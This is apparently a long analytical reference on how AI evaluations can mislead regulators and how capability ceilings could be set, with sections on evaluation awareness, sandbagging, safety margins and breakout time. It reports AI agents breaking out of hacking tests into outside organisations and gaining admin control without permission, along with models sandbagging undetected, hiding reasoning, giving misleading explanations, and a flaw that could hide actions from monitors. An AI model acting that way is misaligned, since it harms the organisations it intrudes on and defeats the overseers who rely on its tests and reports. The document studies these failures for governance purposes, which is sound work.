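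OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some tests were so lenient that an incomplete fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

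AI has made such audits cheaper, but they still require judgement. Among the same flagged tasks in SWE-bench Pro, AI investigators supervised by a researcher judged 200 to be broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. The audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only problems that a model often failed, so it was unlikely to detect tests that were too easy to pass.

Faulty tasks matter most when a regulator needs evidence of very high reliability. METR estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

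### Small and late studies

Some questions need experiments with people. A randomised trial published in February 2026 examined whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology, which bears on the risk that amateurs could make biological weapons. In the trial, 77 participants could use AI models and 76 could use only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the full sequence of tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6%).

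With groups of this size, the trial would probably have missed anything short of a very large effect, so this result is weak evidence that AI gave no help. The trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised the completion rate to about 22%, more than three times the rate in the other group. A later analysis of the individual laboratory tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible both with AI somewhat reducing novices' chance of success and with AI more than doubling it.

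The trial used models from mid-2025. Companies had released stronger ones by the time the results appeared, so anyone who applied the findings to the newest models would probably have underestimated them. The trial's small size could also have led to underestimation, because small studies tend to miss real effects.

Larger trials would fix the first problem but worsen the second. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.4-fold rise from a completion rate of 6.6%, researchers would need about 3,300 participants. They could save time by recruiting and training participants before a model is ready and giving them access before its release, if the company cooperates. In the meantime, a regulator should ask which effects a study has ruled out, as this one did not rule out a doubling.

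### Models that recognise tests

Careful engineers could in principle reduce all of the errors above. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to deal with because it may grow as models become more capable.

Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in a fraction *q* of real opportunities but never in a test that it recognises. If it recognises a share *a* of the tests, the evaluators will measure a rate of

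*q* × (1 − *a*).

They underestimate the true rate by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*):

| Share of tests the model recognises | Factor by which evaluators underestimate misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 |
| 20.6% | 1.26 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |

The first two rows match an OpenAI training run in which evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. If the model had been misaligned in the way described, it would still have revealed about four-fifths of its misbehaviour. The problem is more serious at higher levels, where a rise in awareness from 90% to 99% makes the error ten times as large while the test results appear to improve.

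The average may also understate the problem. Tests for dangerous behaviour often involve contrived situations, such as a secret left in plain view, and a model might recognise nearly all of these but few ordinary tests. Researchers also often measure awareness by looking for it in a model's written reasoning. A model like Astra, which writes down less of what would incriminate it, could therefore seem less aware than it is.

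METR saw substantial situational awareness in Sol, along with open cheating and attempts to conceal misbehaviour. It found it somewhat reassuring how open the cheating was, because a company that catches such behaviour would probably catch more serious misalignment too. METR says it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It thinks tests before release cannot show whether they have, and that outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out.

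The most promising remedy for evaluation awareness is to make tests resemble real use, for example by building them from tasks that employees have given to models. Evaluators can also watch what models do after release. Neither method works well for the most dangerous situations, because nobody wants to give a model a real chance to seize a data centre, and tests with too much access to the outside world have already affected real systems. Researchers could also try to suppress a model's internal representation of being in a test and see whether its behaviour changes, but they would have to be confident that they had found all of that representation.

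### Deliberate underperformance

Evaluation awareness can distort capability scores as well as behaviour. If a model has information that a high score will lead to restrictions, it may sandbag even if its developer has not instructed it to. Sandbagging makes the capability estimate too low, whether the model or the developer is responsible.

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect sandbagging that a developer had designed. This is plausible because the developer would need staff, code and training data to produce it, and auditors with enough access could look for all three. But if a model started sandbagging by itself, there may be no instruction for auditors to find.

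Attempts to detect sandbagging have had mixed success. Astra, for example, was able to underperform undetected in OpenAI's adversarial tests. Extra training on the tested task is one of the more useful detection methods, but it can also teach the model something new. Evaluators may then wrongly conclude that an honest model was sandbagging and overestimate its original ability. Most experiments use models that researchers have trained to underperform, and a method that works on those might fail on a model that learned to underperform in some other way.

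A weak model is unlikely to sandbag well, because it would have to recognise the test, guess what score would seem normal and make believable mistakes, all without leaving signs of this in its reasoning. More capable models should be better at each of these. Tests could therefore be quite accurate for models far below the maximum controllable level and least accurate for models close to it. Evaluators who checked their methods only on the weaker models would not notice this loss of accuracy.

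Repeating a test does not reduce this kind of error. If a model gives the same false impression every time, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate that is still wrong.

### Castle Bravo

Nuclear weapons designers made a mistake of this sort in 1954. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, but the bomb produced 15.

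The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers knew that lithium-6 would produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when neutrons struck it. They treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as practically inert. But the very fast neutrons in the explosion split lithium-7 too, producing more tritium and more neutrons. The extra fusion also drove more fission in the bomb's uranium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died later that year.

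The designers would have got roughly 6 megatons however many times they repeated their calculation, because it would have left out the same reaction each time. To find the error, someone would have had to question the assumption about lithium-7 and measure how the isotope behaved under fast neutrons.

AI evaluations have the same weakness. METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Mythos Preview reflects the uncertainty from using a limited set of tasks. This interval relies on the assumptions that the model tried and that the tasks represent the skill being measured. If either is false, the true value may lie well outside the interval. As with the bomb, the assumptions are most likely to fail under conditions that earlier tests did not cover. Evaluators should therefore look for mechanisms they have left out, as well as run more trials of the ones they know.

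The AI problem is harder in several respects. Physicists had a detailed theory of nuclear explosions that lacked one important reaction, but nobody has a comparable theory that predicts a model's abilities from its training. Lithium-7 behaves the same way in every bomb, so physicists could correct later designs after one bad surprise. A new AI model may fail in a way that its predecessor did not, and unlike lithium, it may conceal what it can do. The available fuel limited the explosion at Bikini, whereas a loss of control over AI might continue to get worse.

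AI developers do have one advantage over the bomb designers, because they can interrupt a training run, test the unfinished model and decide whether to continue. Nobody could stop the bomb's reaction halfway to see whether it was following the prediction.

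## Setting the ceiling below the danger point and raising it in steps

A developer who can interrupt a training run still needs to know at what score to stop. That score has to be below the best estimate of the maximum controllable level, because the estimate may be wrong and models may keep improving while officials decide what to do.

### A formula for the margin

The following formula is this reference's own:

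permitted level = estimated danger point − measurement error − growth before anyone can respond − gains after testing.

The estimated danger point is the evaluators' best estimate of the maximum controllable level. Suppose they put it at 200 on a scale like the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best models gain 15 points a year. All figures in this example are invented.

| Term | Points | What it covers |
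|---|---|---|
| Estimated danger point | 200 | The best estimate for the given safeguards and uses |
| Measurement error | −3 | Tests that make a model look weaker than it is |
| Growth before anyone can respond | −7.5 | Six months of progress at 15 points a year |
| Gains after testing | −2 | Better prompts and tools that users find later |
| Permitted level | 187.5 | |

The allowance for growth is there because a company might train past the ceiling, secretly or by mistake. Inspectors then have to notice, officials have to agree on what happened, and someone has to make the company stop. If this takes six months, the company's AI gains 7.5 points.

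Adding the allowances in full assumes that the worst cases happen together. If the measurement error and the later gains were independent, a statistician might combine them as the square root of 3² + 2², which is 3.6 points instead of 5. But poor elicitation can cause both, so the smaller figure is hard to justify.

The three points for measurement error are probably far too few, because they cover only error in the model's score, and the danger point is much harder to estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes a method for setting common thresholds. For AI R&D automation, the threshold is a given increase in the rate of AI progress. For biological weapons, the method still lacks a key input, experts' estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack. If evaluators could be wrong about the danger point by 15 points, replacing the three-point allowance with one of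 15 would lower the permitted level by 12 points, or almost ten months of progress, to 175.5.

Under the formula, better safeguards would justify a higher ceiling by raising the danger point, and better tests would do so by reducing the error. With the figures in the table, cutting the response time from six months to three would raise the ceiling by 3.75 points, more than measuring the model's score perfectly would. A government might therefore gain as much from rehearsing an emergency shutdown as from paying for better benchmarks.

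### When progress speeds up

The example assumes that models improve at a constant rate, but automating AI R&D could change that rate. At 15 points a year, a 20-point gap lasts 1.33 years. If the rate starts at 15 but doubles with every 10 points gained, the same gap lasts only 0.72 years. The first ten points take nearly six months and the next ten take about three.

A wider gap above the ceiling then helps less and less. Each ten points take half as long as the ten before, so on this assumption even an unlimited gap would last less than a year. Real progress would run into a shortage of chips or the time that experiments take, but perhaps not soon enough. The growth that regulators have to allow for depends heavily on how fast they can act:

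| Response time | Growth at a constant 15 points a year | Growth if the rate doubles every 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.75 | 4.3 |
| 6 months | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| 9 months | 11.25 | 21.8 |
| 11 months | 13.75 | 44 |

A regulator that takes nine months to respond needs to know whether progress is accelerating, while one that can respond within three months barely does. The slower regulator may not find out in time, since METR took more than nine months to detect the change at Anthropic.

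Lowering the ceiling also makes progress start more slowly, if weaker models are slower research assistants. In the accelerating example, starting ten points lower adds almost a year, because progress through those ten points runs at between half and full speed.

### Breakout time

Arms controllers often state a safety margin as breakout time, the time it would take to get from what an agreement permits to what it forbids. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was built around it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), a think tank, Iran accepted verifiable limits that would give the world at least a year's warning of an attempt to build a bomb, and these were meant to last a decade. Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* (2025), discussed the idea in connection with AI. (The IAEA is the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate.)

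A more detailed proposal appeared in September 2026, shortly before a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. It would set the capability ceiling so that a skilled and well-funded team would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous AI, meaning AI that can improve itself without human help or enable a biological attack. The target is as long as three years partly because forecasts of AI progress are uncertain. If the true time were a third of the estimate, a three-year target would still leave governments a year, while a one-year target would leave them four months.

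With the invented figures above, and assuming steady progress, two years of warning would mean allowing 30 points for growth instead of 7.5, which would lower the permitted level from 187.5 to 165. Three years of warning would lower it to 150. If companies already had a model at 170, they would have to give it up.

According to the proposal, the real world is in this position. At the current pace, fully autonomous self-improvement may be only one or two years away, so freezing AI where it stands would not provide enough warning. The proposal tentatively recommends that companies should delete the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's strongest models.

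Even that might not be enough. Anyone can download the best open-weight models, which by the author's estimate are six to eight months behind the leading companies' private ones. Deleting every private model would therefore leave the world roughly 18 to 32 months from danger, which is less than three years and possibly less than two. These figures assume that the group breaking out works as fast as today's leading companies, so a limit on chips would lengthen them. The proposal treats limits on capability and limits on chips as partly interchangeable. A pause that permits GPT-6 might offer the same breakout time as one that permits only a weaker model but lets each company keep twice as many chips.

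Breakout time is useful because it measures how long a government has to act, but no instrument can measure it for AI. Inspectors could estimate Iran's from its uranium stock and centrifuges, and having half the uranium for a bomb did not make the other half easier to enrich. With AI, each advance can speed up the next, so the estimate depends on a forecast of research that nobody has done yet. Two honest experts could therefore give estimates for the same model that differ by years.

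Inspectors would also find deletion hard to confirm, because a company could keep a copy of a model's weights, and copying them leaves the original intact. Brundage points out that inspectors would struggle to keep track of the hundred largest data centres or models, let alone the top thousand. They might also miss a company's decision to switch off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research. And giving up the best models would remove some of the help with safety research that Plan A is meant to obtain.

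Plan A gets its warning time mainly from control over chips. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives the scenario's estimate that only two months separate top-expert-dominating AI from superintelligence on the default path. Yet Astral Codex Ten reports Plan A's calculation that a government hiding 1.5% of its computing power would need more than a decade to cause an intelligence explosion. The capability gap at Plan A's ceiling is therefore small, so inspectors have to keep large numbers of chips out of secret projects.

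That becomes harder as algorithms improve. *Is a pause enforceable* (2026) estimates that enforcement probably stops working at around 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips), assuming nobody actively hides the chips. If a dangerous training run needed a million such chips today and algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the requirement would fall to 10,000 in a little over four years.

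The supply of chips matters even if algorithms stop improving. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models two countries that both stop improving their AI but keep building data centres. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the other's frozen models if it secretly resumed. After two years it would need only 5.74 months, because it would have far more computing power. In this example, the agreement remains worth keeping for both sides for about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

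Gan takes many of the inputs from the AI Futures Project's guesses, so the figures in months are only illustrative. The mechanism is convincing, though, and it complicates Plan A's long hold, because the number of chips would grow enormously in that time. To keep the same breakout time, regulators would have to lower the ceiling during the hold, respond faster or limit the number of chips.

### Four ways to slow companies down

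A lower growth rate also reduces the margin that regulators need. If regulation cut progress from 15 points a year to 5, six months of growth would take up 2.5 points, and the permitted level in the example would rise to 192.5. The AI Futures Project suggests four options for doing this in the United States:

| Option | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Training of stronger models | Preparing data for later and making existing models cheaper to run |
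| Minimum shares of compute for customers and for published safety work | Compute left for capability research | How much researchers achieve with that compute |
| Only older models for AI R&D | How much the newest AI speeds up its own development | Research by people and older models |
| Maximum risk set by assessors | The estimated danger itself | The speed of progress, and any mistakes the assessors make |

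The pause is the simplest option and is meant as a stopgap. In one version, companies could use their compute only to serve customers and would have to leave the rest idle. This would stop frontier training, but also safety research that needs a lot of compute. An exception for safety work would force inspectors to decide which research is really about safety.

The second option avoids that decision by making companies publish the results of their safety work and, with some exceptions, the code. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would be funding work that its competitors could use. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5% to limit the loss if companies misused it. Companies would also have to promise not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Otherwise an outside firm could pose as a customer, generate training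 data and sell it back.

The third option, the nine-month wait before companies can use a new model for AI R&D, has little effect while AI contributes little to research, but its effect grows as research is automated. Sceptics who expect no intelligence explosion would therefore lose little by accepting it. Auditors would have to judge whether a given piece of AI work counts as AI R&D, which the AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do.

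The project regards the fourth option, a monthly risk bound such as 1%, as the best if governments carry it out well. Several outside assessors would estimate each company's risk, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company could then earn permission to go faster by adopting a safer design, whereas the other three options would slow it down whatever design it used. But the estimates depend on judgement, and companies have a strong incentive to dispute them. The project also warns that a rule about next month's risk gives companies little reason to fund long-term safety research.

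*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides the danger into two parts, one that accumulates with every month a model is in use and another that accumulates with every increase in capability. A pause removes only the second. Slower progress adds months of use without reducing the number of capability gains, so it makes people safer only if they learn something in the extra time.

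The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when the models are most dangerous and also most helpful for safety research. Gan's paper on agreements casts doubt on this timing if a rival country keeps racing. In its example, both the monthly risk limit and the rule about older models reduce the leading country's chance of causing a catastrophe but raise the world's chance of one, because they slow the leader late in the process, when its rival can catch up at a high level of capability with less safety knowledge. Minimum compute shares spread the delay more evenly.

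The project would begin with the pause or skip it, then adopt either the second or third option, but not both, and move to the fourth as assessors gained experience. Its members agree that strict limits should apply once companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median forecasts for that point range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to impose strict limits today, but all would start a moderate trial immediately.

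### One step of a staged scale-up

None of the four options tells a regulator when to let a more capable model through. Suppose the ceiling is at 170 and a company asks to go to 175. A careful step might run as follows:

1. The company proposes the increase and describes the planned model, its safeguards, its uses and the number of copies. Before training starts, the regulator fixes the tests, the pass marks and the results that would lead it to withdraw permission.
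2. Outside evaluators test the model at intervals during training and again at the end, with the best tools they can find. If the model passes 175 early, the company stops the run.
3. The company submits a safety case for the finished model. Reviewers look for missing assumptions, and attack teams try to defeat the safeguards.
4. If the case holds up, the regulator allows limited use. There might be a thousand copies instead of a million, and none of them would help to train a successor.
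5. For a fixed period, inspectors compare what happens with what the safety case predicted. They record near misses as well as harm.
6. The regulator then raises the ceiling to 175 for normal use, holds it at 170 or lowers it.

In this sequence, a model above the ceiling exists before the regulator raises the ceiling, because a model has to be trained before it can be tested. Even limited use of that model is therefore part of the risk. The safeguards during steps 2 to 5 have to be strong enough for a model that may fail its tests.

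If a model does fail its test, Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated pausing*, suggest that the developer should stop training it and similar models, stop deploying them, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research. Other developers would receive a warning and do the same, since they may be about to create the same capability. Developers would meanwhile contain the model and investigate why it failed. Alaga and Schuett also pass on the advice that companies should plan other uses for the idle chips and avoid promising release dates. A failed test is much more expensive for a company that has announced a launch for next month.

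A developer that decides to hold must then decide how long to wait. In an example from Gan's paper on risk ceilings, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety knowledge, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. At the assumed rate, this would take at least 17.2 months for a company that put all its compute into safety. The company has at most 30 months before a rival catches up, which is enough time. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it were less than 57% as productive as the example assumes, no schedule could meet both the risk limit and the deadline.

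If a company does the safety research first, it later needs a smaller share of its chips for capability research. In the example, compute grows fourfold in a year, so a company that waits a year can do its planned capability research with an eighth of its chips instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This advantage depends on more chips becoming available during the wait, and the same growth shortens breakout time.

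Companies and governments may also raise a ceiling for reasons that have little to do with how the last step went. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one provider's policy, which allows the company to raise its threshold if public evidence suggests that more capable models are safe. The board must approve the change, with input from outside advisers. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the Americans and Chinese bargain over a disputed training practice, and a ban requires a majority of nations, weighted by bargaining power. A regulator could more easily resist such pressure if it published the conditions for an increase before the tests began.

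### How small errors add up

If a regulator has a 2% chance of wrongly approving each of 15 independent steps, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or 26%. To keep that chance at 5%, the regulator would have to reduce its chance of error at each step to about one in 300.

It could take fewer, larger steps. Suppose the ceiling has to rise by 45 points in all, models improve by 15 points a year while companies are training, and each step ends with six months of observation:

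| Size of each step | Number of steps | Total time | Chance of a wrong approval at 2% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 15 | 10.5 years | 26% |
| 5 points | 9 | 7.5 years | 17% |
| 9 points | 5 | 5.5 years | 10% |
| 15 points | 3 | 4.5 years | 6% |

The last column makes large steps look better than they are, because a regulator is more likely to misjudge a model that is far beyond anything it has seen. If the chance of error is proportional to the size of the step, the total is 26% or 27% in every row. Large steps then save time without reducing the risk, and a mistake on a large step can do more harm. A 15-point step is bigger than the 12.5-point margin in the earlier example.

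Steps can also be too small to measure reliably. If each score has an error of three points, the difference between two scores has an error of about 4.2. A regulator that raised the ceiling by three points might be unable to tell the new model from the old one, and it would learn little about the next increase from six months without incidents. With these figures, steps of five to nine points seem most sensible.

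Errors at different steps are unlikely to be independent. If the same evaluators use the same tests each time, one mistaken assumption can make many approvals wrong. That makes the chance of at least one error lower than 26%, but it also makes a run of successful steps weaker evidence than it seems. The regulator may have been wrong from the beginning and not yet have reached the level where the mistake matters.

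The later steps are probably more dangerous than the early ones. If the chance of error were 1% for each of the first ten steps and 4% for each of the last five, the total would still be 26%, but a regulator that stopped after ten steps would face only about 10%. Observation also reduces the risk, because a wrong approval does harm only if nobody corrects it in time. If inspectors caught half of the mistakes before they did harm, the total for 15 steps at 2% each would fall to 14%.

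### Sudden jumps

A staged scale-up works best if capability rises smoothly. The AI Futures Project expects that companies will need a contingency plan for a training run that produces a more capable model than predicted. Frequent tests during training reduce this risk.

They do not help with a jump that comes after approval, like the one OpenAI got from GPT-5.6 Sol by changing two settings. Nobody knows how many points such a discovery would add on a general scale, but an allowance of two points could easily be too small. The discovery could also affect every approved model at once. Models that go on learning while they work would be even harder to allow for, because they would no longer be the versions the regulator approved.

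A new algorithm could cause the largest jump in capability. In the discussion of Plan A's release, a commenter told the AI Futures Project that limits on data centres would fail if researchers published a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and favoured restricting what researchers may publish. Someone from the project replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, but was open to them if there were the political will. Plan A tries to slow algorithmic progress, but it also makes frontier research public, so a dangerous discovery inside a monitored laboratory could quickly reach people outside the agreement.

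### Lowering the ceiling again

A new model design can reduce the maximum controllable level, so regulators may have to lower the ceiling even if no model has become more capable. If the danger point fell from 200 to 190, the permitted level in the example would drop to 177.5, which might be below the capability of models that companies were already using legally.

A company can withdraw a model quickly if it runs every copy on its own servers. It can cut off customers, reduce the number of copies or return to an older model kept ready. Once it releases the weights, it can do none of this, so Alaga and Schuett advise developers not to release frontier models openly. Theft could also put the weights beyond the company's control, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined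 states from stealing them.

People also keep what they have learned. After the United States left the Iran deal in 2018, Iran gained experience with faster centrifuges. By 2021 the Carnegie Endowment was warning that a return to the deal's exact terms would provide nowhere near the original level of confidence. *Coming Up Short*, a blog post that describes its own calculations as crude, estimates that even a new deal that removed all of Iran's enriched uranium and installed centrifuges would add less breakout time than the 2015 agreement did. Similarly, if a government ordered companies to delete a model, they would still have the methods they used to build it and could rebuild it faster.

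Plan A's arrangements for destroying the new data centres would only partly help. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explains that China would put its new data centres in Canada and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, where each would be exposed to the other's forces. If the deal collapsed, each government would destroy its own chips to stop its rival from seizing them. This would slow the next training run and reduce the number of copies that could run, but a single surviving set of weights could still run on the remaining chips.

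Lowering the ceiling would also be expensive once companies and public services depended on the newest models. An official who asked them to go back to older models would have to justify immediate losses with evidence of a danger that might never materialise. Regulators could make the ceiling easier to lower by giving every increase an expiry date. If permission to use models above 170 lapsed after a year unless the regulator renewed it, the company would have to show that the higher ceiling was still safe, and the ceiling would drop back if the regulator could not reach a decision.

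## How AI developers and governments misjudge risk

A yearly renewal makes a regulator look at the evidence again, but doesn't ensure that anyone interprets it correctly. Even with accurate tests and a sensible margin, people may miss a warning, attribute it to something harmless, change the rule so that it no longer counts, or accept that the danger is real and carry on anyway. It matters which of these happens, because more tests won't make a company safer if it ignores the warnings they produce.

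### Breaches that went unnoticed

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had exposed any of OpenAI's data.

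On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity inside their systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that they learned the rest after asking Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and hearing that it had already done so. By then it was 20 July, 12 days after the agents had begun the internet activity that led to the attack. Mink, in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*, notes that the relevant monitors were not running while the agents were being tested.

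Other breaches took much longer to come out:

| Breach in 2026 | When it happened | When the company disclosed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July | 8–10 days |
| OpenAI's agents, Australia's Medicare portal | June | 10 September, to the government | 10–14 weeks |
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | From April | 30 July | Up to 17 weeks |
| Google's Gemini, three companies | May | 18 September | 16–20 weeks |

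Most of these dates come from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the April date comes from the Anadolu Agency. Meta disclosed a similar breach on 5 August. The Anthropic, Meta and Google models were all taking misconfigured security tests that let them reach real organisations.

The gaps include time when a company knew about a problem but had not yet told anyone. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach in August, so it knew for at least ten days before it informed the Australian government. Google went public only after the *Wall Street Journal* made inquiries. The margin in the earlier example allowed six months from a breach of the ceiling to its correction. A delay like Google's could use up more than four of those months before officials met.

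These are only the breaches that someone found, and the true number is probably higher, though nobody can say by how much. Anthropic found its own by reviewing 141,000 past test runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review of past activity has led it to notify more than 100 organisations. In a separate pilot review, METR and the research group Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

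### Warnings explained away

Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff had already seen a good deal:

| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents left one another messages and reached the internet without permission | The agents' activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious activity, which responders traced to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
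| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | Engineers took the service offline and repaired the flaws |
| 7 July | | OpenAI restarted the hacking tests |
| 8 July | | Agents reached the internet by a new route |

On 27 June the responders correctly explained that the activity came from a test in which agents were supposed to carry out attacks. But their explanation did not establish whether the attack was staying inside the test.

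In early July, engineers treated the problem as a software flaw. They fixed it, but the fix did not change the agents' tendency to look for flaws, and a day after the tests resumed the agents had found another. OpenAI's report says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate how significant the agents' messages to one another were. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI later concluded its alignment had failed as much as its security. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds a likely reason: in some training runs, agents had received rewards after getting round their restrictions.

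OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but it says so with hindsight, and a monitoring team may see many similar alerts that come to nothing. Even so, staff don't need to be sure an alert is serious before they stop a test. If stopping a test costs $100,000 and a serious breach costs $100 million, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach is above 1 in 1,000. Staff who correctly judge that an alert is 99% likely to be harmless should still stop the test, because a 1% chance of a breach is ten times that threshold.

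### How the Challenger warnings became normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 because of a problem NASA had known about for more than four years. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in shuttle booster rockets as early as 1981. The design did not allow for any such damage, but shuttles kept returning safely, and managers came to regard it as an acceptable risk. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

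On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest launch so far. The next morning's forecast was far colder. NASA managers objected that the evidence was inconclusive, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The officials who gave final approval did not know about the disagreement. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven people on board died.

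The evidence that cold affected the seals was stronger than it looked that evening. The discussion concentrated on flights with damaged seals, and because these had happened in both warm and cold weather, temperature seemed not to matter much. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also considered the flights without damage. Seals were damaged on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below, but on only three of the twenty warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

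NASA's managers had also treated past success as far stronger evidence of safety than it was. Some put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight. By the rule of three, 24 flights without a disaster show only that the risk per flight is probably below about 1 in 8.

The comparison is loose because OpenAI's staff had weeks rather than years to get used to what their agents were doing. But they could have reasoned the same way, as the agents had been sending messages since May and nothing terrible had happened. In a staged scale-up, each step that passes without harm will make the next odd result easier to accept, unless someone has written down in advance which results are unacceptable.

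### Thresholds that move

A written limit doesn't help if the company can change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out what the company must do as its models become more capable, and once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that pledge when it replaced the policy with a version built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

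There is a serious case for the new condition. If the most careful company stops alone, less careful ones keep going, and the world may end up with a more dangerous model at the frontier. But the condition has nothing to do with how dangerous Anthropic's model is. The same model could justify a pause when Anthropic was far ahead but not when the race was close. The race is usually close, since American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

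OpenAI's framework has a similar clause. Mink notes that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. If two companies have such policies, each can cite the other to justify relaxing its requirements, and both can end up below the standard either would have kept alone.

Companies should sometimes change their thresholds, because the first versions were partly guesswork. A change is easier to trust if the company makes it before knowing how its next model will score, and if the reason concerns danger rather than competitors. Anthropic's rewrite does not meet the second condition. That does not make it dishonest, since Anthropic changed the rule openly, but anyone who had relied on the old pledge to plan a staged scale-up would have suddenly lost an important safeguard, though the evidence about AI had not changed.

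OpenAI has called for shared limits on AI, but they are still so vague that they would be hard to break. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for coordinated restraint without giving a numerical trigger for a pause. *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) describes his November proposal, under which companies would stop at an agreed limit until their ability to monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". He suggested a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning as one example, but the proposal did not specify the milestone or who would verify it. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, which would evolve over time, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

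### Seeing the danger and carrying on

In November, the news site Axios reported that people at the two leading companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, thought the danger was already present. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources. Some employees believed the problems were fixable, while others wanted their companies to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. In tests, some unreleased models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

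Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that several employees feared executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were and would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said Anthropic might hold back "even when it costs us".

Two dozen anonymous sources cannot show what most employees think, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. But these sources have used models that outsiders have never seen. Their account does not establish that the executives secretly share their worry. An executive who sincerely believes the risk is small has explained a warning away rather than ignored it, and that mistake may be harder to correct.

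The evidence that companies recognise the danger in general is better. Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in its share prospectus. Pachocki made his September call for restraint three days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as its most intelligent and best-aligned model.

A company can think, without contradiction, that its latest model is acceptable and that the whole industry is moving too fast. But companies approve models one at a time. Each approval may look reasonable to the people who sign it, yet nobody has to approve continuing at the industry's current pace.

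### What the pauses show

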